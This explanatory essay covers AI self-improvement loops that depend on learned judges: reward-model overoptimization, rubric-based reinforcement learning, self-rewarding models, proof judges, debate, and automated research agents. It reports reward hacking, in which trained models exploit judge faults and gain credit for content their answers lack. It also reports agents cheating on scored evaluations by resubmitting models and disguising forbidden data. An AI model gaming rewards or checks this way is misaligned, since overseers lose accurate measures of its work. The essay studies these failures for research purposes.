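No proof checker or rulebook can decide whether a medical explanation or a short story is good. A training loop for such tasks has to rely on a judge instead of a verifier, and even an accurate judge can pass mostly bad work. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at hard problems and 1% of them are good. The judge passes all 100 good attempts and 5% of the 9,900 bad ones, which is 495. It classifies about 95% of the attempts correctly, but only 100 of the 595 it passes on for training, or about 17%, are good.

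The loop can recover from this if the judge's mistakes are random. If each new model exactly reproduces the mix of answers that the judge passed, 17% of its answers will be good after one round, 80% after two and 99% after three. But if the judge always passes the same kind of bad answer, the first new model will produce only good answers and bad ones of that kind. The judge will pass them all, so the share of good answers will stay at 17%.

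Wrongly rejecting good work does less harm than wrongly accepting bad work. Given 100 good attempts and about 10,000 bad ones, a judge that rejects half of the good attempts but passes only 0.1% of the bad ones would pass 50 good attempts and about 10 bad ones, so 83% of the training data would be good. The developer would have to generate more attempts to make up for the good ones rejected.

### The gap between generating and judging

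A loop gains only while the system can recognize better work than it can reliably produce. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, express this as a number, the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f after selection by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that judges them, and J is the average true quality. If selection keeps the answers that the judge passes, the gap is the accuracy of those answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the example above, the gap is 17% − 1%, or 16 percentage points. One round of training improves the model by at least the gap minus any loss in distillation.

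Song and colleagues had language models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and judge every answer themselves. The team used known answers only to measure how much accuracy improved when the answers each model rated highly were favoured. In school mathematics, this gain was zero or negative for the smallest models with nearly every way of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models had a positive gain when they reasoned step by step before giving a score. As a share of the largest possible gain, the improvement grew with the computation used in pretraining.

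On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model. Checking an answer about who won an election in 1920 requires the same fact as giving the answer, so a model that lacks the fact can do neither.

By contrast, a filled sudoku grid is much easier to check than to complete, but this only helps a model that can do the checking. On small 4×4 puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 9% of the puzzles, and selecting answers by its own judgement raised this by 17 percentage points. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that these models' training text included plenty of examples of checking mathematics but very few of checking sudoku.

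The team also repeated the loop on school mathematics with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The models also became less likely to find at least one correct answer in many attempts, possibly because they failed to recognize rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. This resembles the case above in which the judge always passes the same kind of bad answer. Newer models may judge better than these older ones, but the experiment gives no evidence that a larger model can repeat the loop for longer.

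Combining several ways of judging answers helped a little. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

### Learned reward models

For years, the usual substitute for a verifier was a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, a network learns to predict which one they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. The developer can then score millions of answers without more human comparisons, but this also gives the policy many chances to find answers that the network overrates.

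Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against such a reward. Human ratings were too expensive, so the team used the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labeled by the large model, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

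For best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, true quality followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the outputs have moved, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The fall back to the starting level would take about 24 million answers per question. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), and can travel much further along it because each training step starts from the previous one.

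Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised true quality. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues show that if the score is true quality plus well-behaved, independent noise, true quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. The observed decline therefore points to faults in the score that training can exploit, or to noise with unusual extremes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve when models are trained on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In both cases, the developer should stop training when true quality peaks, but the reward that drives the training doesn't show where that peak is.

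### Models that judge themselves

A reward model of this kind stays fixed while the policy improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues therefore used one model both to answer and to judge. Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each instruction, scored them and trained on the resulting preferences. Over three rounds, it got better at both following instructions and judging answers. It then outranked versions of Claude 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, where another language model does the scoring. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), such methods do poorly in mathematics, where a fluent answer can still be wrong.

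A model can also write tests instead of giving scores. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), language models developed strategies for video games, guided by tests they wrote themselves. In all 35 combinations of model and game that produced valid tests, the final strategy scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the 35 strategies did worse than random play in the actual games.

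Better tools around the model can improve the tests it writes. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that generates verifiers for tasks AI agents carry out on a computer. When it and similar systems managed to produce a verifier, the verifier mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, which is less harmful than accepting wrong ones. But the experiments used benchmarks with official verdicts, so they cannot show how well the method works on tasks that lack a reliable verdict.

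### Rubrics scored by a judge

A rubric replaces one overall score with a list of criteria. For a question about a new medicine, the criteria might be that the answer gives the usual dose, names the main side effects and advises seeing a doctor if they persist. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the weight of all the criteria. Developers use rubrics in medicine and science, and to train models to plan research. The guide in Self-Guided Self-Play also scored problems against a fixed list of qualities.

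In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether higher rubric scores meant better answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions, while either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) scored its answers. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

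With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. To see what the model was learning, the team looked at criteria that the judge had started to count as met since the previous check, and measured how many of them all three panel members rejected:

| Judge used in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
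|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

According to the panel, most of the new credit the model was earning by the end of training with the weak judge was for content its answers did not contain. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, this model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, counted things the answer only implied, or accepted loosely related content.

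A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the starting model's medical answers with those of the model trained by the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

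The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics' weighting and these answers as a correlation, since they did not retrain the model with differently weighted rubrics.

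The study also relies on a panel of models as its standard of quality. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but its overall preferences may still differ from those of doctors or patients. The team ran each training setup only once.

Developers who can't afford such a panel may be able to use the model's own probabilities to decide when to stop training. The team gave the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same model was to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrank while training was improving the model and stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked. However, it can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out.

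### Which faults does training find?

A judge usually has many faults, and training exploits only some of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this by adding a known fault to a judge. The judge gave each answer an ordinary rubric score, plus 0.5 if the answer had a certain irrelevant feature. The team recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when training began to favor the bonus over the rubric score.

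The 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the fault in six of eight setups, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the irrelevant feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, perhaps because training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. On HealthBench, training without an added fault raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the most damaging fault lowered it to 36.1.

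Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which fault a model will exploit first. They worked with mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, but they rewarded the model only when a language-model judge accepted its answer. They listed 14 types of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. For each type they calculated its exposure:

exposure = how often the model produces it × how often the judge accepts it

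Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. One type of worthless answer makes up 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so it earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. Another type makes up 1%, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it earns about 2.3. The first type is more dangerous, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

In all 12 of the main training runs where exploitation occurred, the type of exploit with the highest exposure took hold first, but in only six was it also the type the judge accepted most often. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, one judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while another with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one.

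The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method, like DeepSeek's, strongly reinforces a rare success, so if every genuine attempt fails and the judge accepts a worthless answer, that answer gets a large boost. To progress, a loop needs tasks beyond the model's current ability, but faults in the judge matter most on those tasks.

Lyu and colleagues made exploitation more likely by first training the 1.5-billion-parameter model to exploit faults occasionally, which it almost never did by itself. Without this preparation, it exploited none within 300 training steps. The method also needs a list of known faults, and it predicts only which one the model will exploit first. In several runs, the model later switched mainly to another fault.

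### Changing the target during training

If a model eventually exploits any fixed rubric, the developer can change the rubric before that happens. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried this on short stories with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, so no stronger model was involved. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories and the judge compared every pair on one criterion, such as plot coherence. A story's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Every 100 steps, the team added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight. The earlier criteria shared the rest.

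The team chose the interval of 100 steps based on a separate test, in which they trained on a single criterion. Stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, a pattern much like the one Gao and colleagues had measured.

With the changing rubric, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. On one fiction benchmark, it beat the starting model in 73.9% of comparisons, while a model trained with a fixed rubric and absolute scores won 57.5%. With the fixed rubric, the win rate rose to 69.6% when the judge compared stories instead of scoring them individually, so much of the benefit came from the comparisons.

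This result is more encouraging than that of Mahmoud and colleagues, because people judged the overall quality and preferred the trained model. But the two studies differ in many ways, including the task, the judge and the rubric, so we cannot tell from them which difference matters. People also wrote the criteria in advance, and the same model probably could not have written equally good ones.

Two other papers suggest ways to keep a rubric from becoming a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria at each step. When Motwani and colleagues tested the idea with a fixed rubric, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one fiction benchmark but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that updating a rubric during training only addresses tricks the model has already used. Its method simulates such tricks and repairs the rubric before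 training starts.

### Training a judge of mathematical proofs

A proof in ordinary language is right or wrong even though no program can check it, and experts can usually agree on which it is. This makes it easier to train a good judge for proofs than for stories. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls its judge a verifier, but the judge is a language model and can make mistakes.

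They built it in stages:

1. A model wrote proofs for problems from a set of 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians graded a sample as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally wrong).
2. The judge learned to list the errors in a proof and predict its grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's.
3. This left a loophole, because the judge could give the right grade while inventing the errors that justified it. The mathematicians therefore also graded the judge's reports, and a second judge learned from these grades to check whether the reported errors were real.
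4. A proof writer, which started as a copy of the judge, trained on the judge's grades.

The writer also had to assess its own proof. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times the assessment's accuracy score. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the writer described its errors correctly and nothing if the writer called it perfect. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the judge could easily find errors in them.

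As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the judge needed new training data. Shao and colleagues used extra computation to produce it, having the judge examine each new proof many times and the second judge check every reported error. If enough of the reports giving the lowest grade held up, the proof received that grade. If no reported error held up, it received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. If a single examination has only a 10% chance of finding a real flaw, the chance that at least one of 64 independent examinations finds it is 99.9%. Confirming a reported error is also easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic grades replaced the human ones entirely, and spot checks showed they agreed well with expert opinion.

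The finished model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a difficult exam for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the model's own judge. For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs, examined each 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, which is far more work than a contestant can do in the time allowed.

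This is the strongest result so far for a loop with a learned judge, and it passed human level on one demanding exam. Only the loop's last two rounds used no new human data, and by then experts had taught both judges what a valid proof looks like. Repeated checking also can't catch an error that every copy of the judge misses. Contest problems limit this risk because they have known solutions and experts can grade the proofs, so the team could notice if the automatic grades went wrong.

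### Debate and prover-verifier games

Another approach, debate, aims to make the judge's task easier. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge decide who wins. As in Go, self-play gives each copy an equally strong opponent. If one side claims that a 40-step argument is sound, the other can point to the step it considers wrong, and the judge has to assess only that step. Self-play makes the debaters better at winning, which is useful only if the judge usually rewards the truth. The proposal therefore depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones.

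The evidence on whether debate can replace a verifier is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments. Short debates did not help people who could see little of a text answer difficult questions about it. Debate did help more than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Training debaters by self-play made judges more accurate. Reinforcement learning with a weaker model as the judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. According to the paper's title, debate led people to correct their judgments but did not lead weaker AI models to do so, and those models would have to be the judges in a fully automatic loop.

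*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that debate training with a weaker, frozen language model as the judge leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's scores.

Prover-verifier games have a similar aim. They train one model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) used the correct answer to every problem in training, so it shows how to make solutions easier to check but not how to train without an answer key. Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can also make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions to make them easier to check. Neither study tested on a large scale whether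 people find the results easier to check.

### How far can a loop get beyond its judge?

A model can learn to write better answers than its judge can, without becoming better than the judge at telling good answers from bad ones. Motwani and colleagues showed this with stories. Their judge was a copy of the starting model, and people preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's. Training still helped less than using a larger model would have. It raised the win rate from 12.1% to 40.0% against an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, and from 1.8% to 27.9% against a 14-billion-parameter one.

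Going further is harder because a fixed judge becomes less useful as the policy improves. When Song and colleagues gave the same judge answers from stronger models, the gap shrank, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect. A fixed judge will therefore eventually stop helping, even if the policy never exploits its faults. The judge has to improve too, and something has to keep it accurate as it does. DeepSeekMath-V2 used experts' grades for this.

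Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order. DeepSeekMath-V2 fits this pattern if its judge counts as close to a verifier, since the judge learned from grades that experts could agree on.

None of these experiments shows a loop improving at a task after people could no longer tell better work from worse. This would be hard to show, because researchers would need another way to measure the improvement. Waiting for real outcomes, as with the transit designs, would be too slow for a loop that needs thousands of outcomes.

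## Have these loops reached open-ended research?

Research mixes tasks that a program can score with tasks that even experts find hard to judge. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model makes fewer arithmetic mistakes if it trains only on short solutions. A computer can check within seconds whether the training code runs. A reviewer may need days to notice that the short solutions came from easier problems, which makes the comparison unfair. It may take years to learn whether the question was worth studying.

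| Part of research | What can score it | How soon | How trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Whether other people use the answer | Years | Weak, since luck and fashion also matter |
| Designing a test | The result on a fixed target, if there is one; otherwise reviewers | Minutes to months | Good with a fixed target, weaker with reviewers |
| Running the test | Whether the code runs and passes its checks | Seconds to days | Good |
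| Judging what it shows | Repeating the experiment, or testing on new data | Days to years | Good if somebody does it; weak for a single reading of the results |

The survey by Chen and colleagues treats the first row as a separate bottleneck. A better judge could help a system assess its results, but someone still has to decide what is worth assessing.

Evidence that an AI system does research well doesn't show that a loop improved the system by training it on the results of its own research. A model with fixed weights might find a faster algorithm by trying thousands of programs without getting any better at finding the next one. Most of the published evidence concerns how well systems do research.

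### Research with a score to raise

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. It keeps a collection of scored programs, shows a language model some of the better ones and asks for a change. It runs the changed program, scores it and adds it to the collection. This works only if software can score the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969. It also sped up a calculation that Google uses to train its Gemini models, cutting their training time by about 1%.

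The second result feeds back into AI development because cheaper training helps Google build the next Gemini, and Chen and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve for this reason. But the feedback is weak, because the language models that proposed the changes did not learn from them. In the terms of the earlier template, AlphaEvolve amplifies and selects but does not distill.

In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic describes a similar test that it repeats with every release of its Claude models. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

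Claude is therefore above human level on this task. Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the possible gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. As with OpenAI's mathematics model, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from training loops.

In another project described in the same article, the agents had more freedom. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Anthropic asked Claude agents to work out how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, for a result no better than the weak supervisor, to 100%, for one as good as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment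 themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested such agents on ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct a small open model. Each agent repeated the following cycle:

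1. It reads a survey of earlier research and a list of the methods tried so far, with their scores.
2. It chooses a method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects it if the method copies a stronger model or uses data from the tests.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores it.

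Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(result after training − result before) / (1 − result before)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another, the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, while the ordinary average is 50%. A benchmark with no improvement makes the whole score zero, so an agent gains nothing by correcting only the easiest cases.

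For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

The team also paid 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

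Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people. The human researchers could not test an idea and revise it, whereas the agents' figure comes from the best of about 150 scored methods. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and the scoring error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points too high on average. The results on unseen benchmarks reduce this concern, but the human researchers still had no chance to revise their ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also note that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives.

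The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others tried to disguise forbidden training data, but none of those attempts ranked among the top three methods for the fault it targeted.

Almost every successful method trained the small model partly on its own outputs or on labels produced by fixed rules. So the agents were designing training loops for other models, but the agents' own weights never changed. They improved their scores by searching, reading each other's results and keeping notes.

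In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Sonnet 5's research improved a stronger model, but in correcting known faults rather than in general ability, and Sonnet 5 did not learn from the work.

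### Research that experts have to judge

These projects all gave the agents a score to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without one. The researchers gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, but no access to the papers themselves. One question was about how to control the personality traits a language model displays, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The original authors then graded the results as they would grade submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

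The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate budget for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. The engineering succeeded, but the researchers who ran the study rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak results, and moved on to less ambitious ideas. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried several ways of detecting the change in data, failed, and argued that no method of that kind could work. One of the original authors compared this to proving a general claim from a few examples.

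An AI reviewer gave the agents feedback on their papers. It found many of the faults the authors later found and never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They left more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent. In a second test of one question, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget in about two days, but its paper had most of the same weaknesses.

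Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with a reliable reviewer could lead to rapid progress, because the AI reviewers recognized that two papers were bad even though the agents could not improve them. But since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, and it would be useless for training.

The evidence covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team acknowledges that some of its leading members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the two studies fit the division of research above. Agents based on the same model could design successful methods when a benchmark showed what worked, but they judged their progress poorly when it did not.

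Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement separately, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude proposed a next step from the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal as better in 51% of cases and the later Mythos Preview's in 64%.

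The sample favours Claude because it includes only moments where the researcher had chosen poorly. In 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results suggest that newer models avoid some mistakes that people make, but not that they choose better than people overall.

### Training a model on research

A developer can turn research into a training loop by scoring plans without carrying them out. In late 2025, Goel and colleagues used software to extract research goals from published papers, along with a rubric for each goal. They trained a language model to write plans for these goals, using a frozen copy of the model to score the plans against the rubrics, which the planning model could not see. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals.

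This supports a limited version of the second claim, since the training made the model better at planning. However, nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the model learned what a good plan looks like to a judge with a rubric. The rubrics also came from papers written by people. Other models trained with rubrics have learned to include more of what a judge rewards while making more false statements, and a plan that looks complete can have the same weakness.

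In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si and colleagues had language models propose changes to how other models are trained. An automated system then wrote the code and ran the experiments, and the measured result became the score. The team used this score in two ways.

First, they kept the language model fixed and used its best earlier ideas to prompt new ones, much as AlphaEvolve does. In ten rounds, this search raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% with the standard training method to 69.4%. It also cut the time needed to train another model to a set level of performance from 35.9 minutes to 19.7.

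They then used reinforcement learning to train the model that proposed the ideas. This improved its average idea but not its best ones. The model learned to repeat simple changes that reliably gave a small gain. For example, a model that always proposes a safe change worth 2 points has a higher average than one whose ideas are worth 10 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The second model is more useful to a laboratory that can test ten ideas and keep the best. Training on mathematics problems can cause the same loss of variety, but the loss is more damaging in research, where one unusual success may matter more than many ordinary ones.

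This experiment comes closest to the loop in AlphaGo Zero, because it scores research by its results and trains the model that produced it on that score. Amplification can find better methods, but distillation, at least in this form, did not make the model better at finding new ones. Different training methods might preserve more variety.

Other systems change the software around the model instead of its weights. Kirgis and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and are selected by their scores on programming tests. The agents can become better programmers and so make better changes to themselves, but some parts of the search remain fixed, and success still means scoring well on the tests.

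Companies have made broader claims. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese developer MiniMax described its M2.7 model as "self-evolving" and claimed the model had handled much of its own reinforcement-learning research. The tests were internal and nobody had replicated them, so the claim adds little to the evidence from published experiments.

### How much research do the laboratories automate?

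In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published measures of how much AI contributes to their own research. The two companies measured different things.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This figure counts the agents' running time and does not measure how much they discover.

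The agents still needed a lot of help. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a very small part. People still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

Anthropic's scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the two levels below AL5. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none of the measured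 work was at AL5.

An AL4 task starts with a person's instruction, so the measure gives little information about who chose the question. Anthropic based the measure on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to assess AI's work.

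Neither measure shows whether this help speeds up AI progress, a question the research organization METR studied inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the findings, which METR published on November 5, 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and mainly used the models as assistants.

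Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The overall effect could still be much smaller, because the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up take a growing share of the time. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would go only 1.85 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)). Even infinitely fast AI would only double the speed, unless it also took over some of the other half. Anthropic has already met such a limit, because its people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

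METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck large enough to stop further progress. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public report, so outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion.

The acceleration is a loop in a broad sense, because better models help people build better models. It is not yet a loop like AlphaGo Zero's. People direct it, its gains may come partly from larger networks, and the published findings do not show that any model improved by training on the results of its own research.

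### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers might not need to score open-ended research if practice in mathematics and programming also made models better at it. Pathways AI's *Glimpses of AI Progress* (2025) argues that some of the benefit carries over. DeepSeek-R1 learned to consider an idea, notice a problem and go back, and it does something similar when it writes a story. This shows that the habit carries over, but the essay has no measurements showing that it makes the stories better.

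Experiments show that some skills transfer between subjects where a program can check the answers. Absolute Zero, for example, practised only on computer programs and improved considerably in mathematics. The evidence for transfer to other subjects is less consistent. In a 2025 paper, Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models given extra training in reasoning, and found that for most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other areas. They then trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in different ways. Reinforcement learning generalized well to other kinds of task, while training on written solutions often made the model forget general skills.

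The controlled comparison is the better evidence, because the open models differed in many other ways. It suggests that the kind of training used in these loops does transfer to other tasks. But those tasks, such as answering questions and following instructions, were still scored, and none required a model to decide over several days whether a line of research was worth continuing.

Results from the laboratories are closer to that situation but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks, as judged by another Claude model, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. These tasks include problems where the engineer does not know in advance what the answer looks like. The gain could come from skills learned on tasks with clear answers or from training on similar open-ended sessions, but Anthropic does not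 disclose enough to tell.

By contrast, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were excellent engineers but poor judges of their own research. This suggests that whatever practice made them good at programming did not fully transfer to research judgement. Testing whether it transferred at all would require the same models' results from before that practice.

### Learning from the world

Silver and Sutton propose to avoid the question of transfer by having AI agents in any field act in the world over long periods and learn from what happens. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data is running out as a source of progress in areas such as mathematics, programming and science, and cannot contain discoveries nobody has made.

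Their rewards would come from measurements instead of a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, a tutor from exam results, and a system designing materials from tests of their strength. People would still influence the goal. If a user asked to get fitter, the system would decide how to combine the relevant measurements and adjust that combination if the user was dissatisfied.

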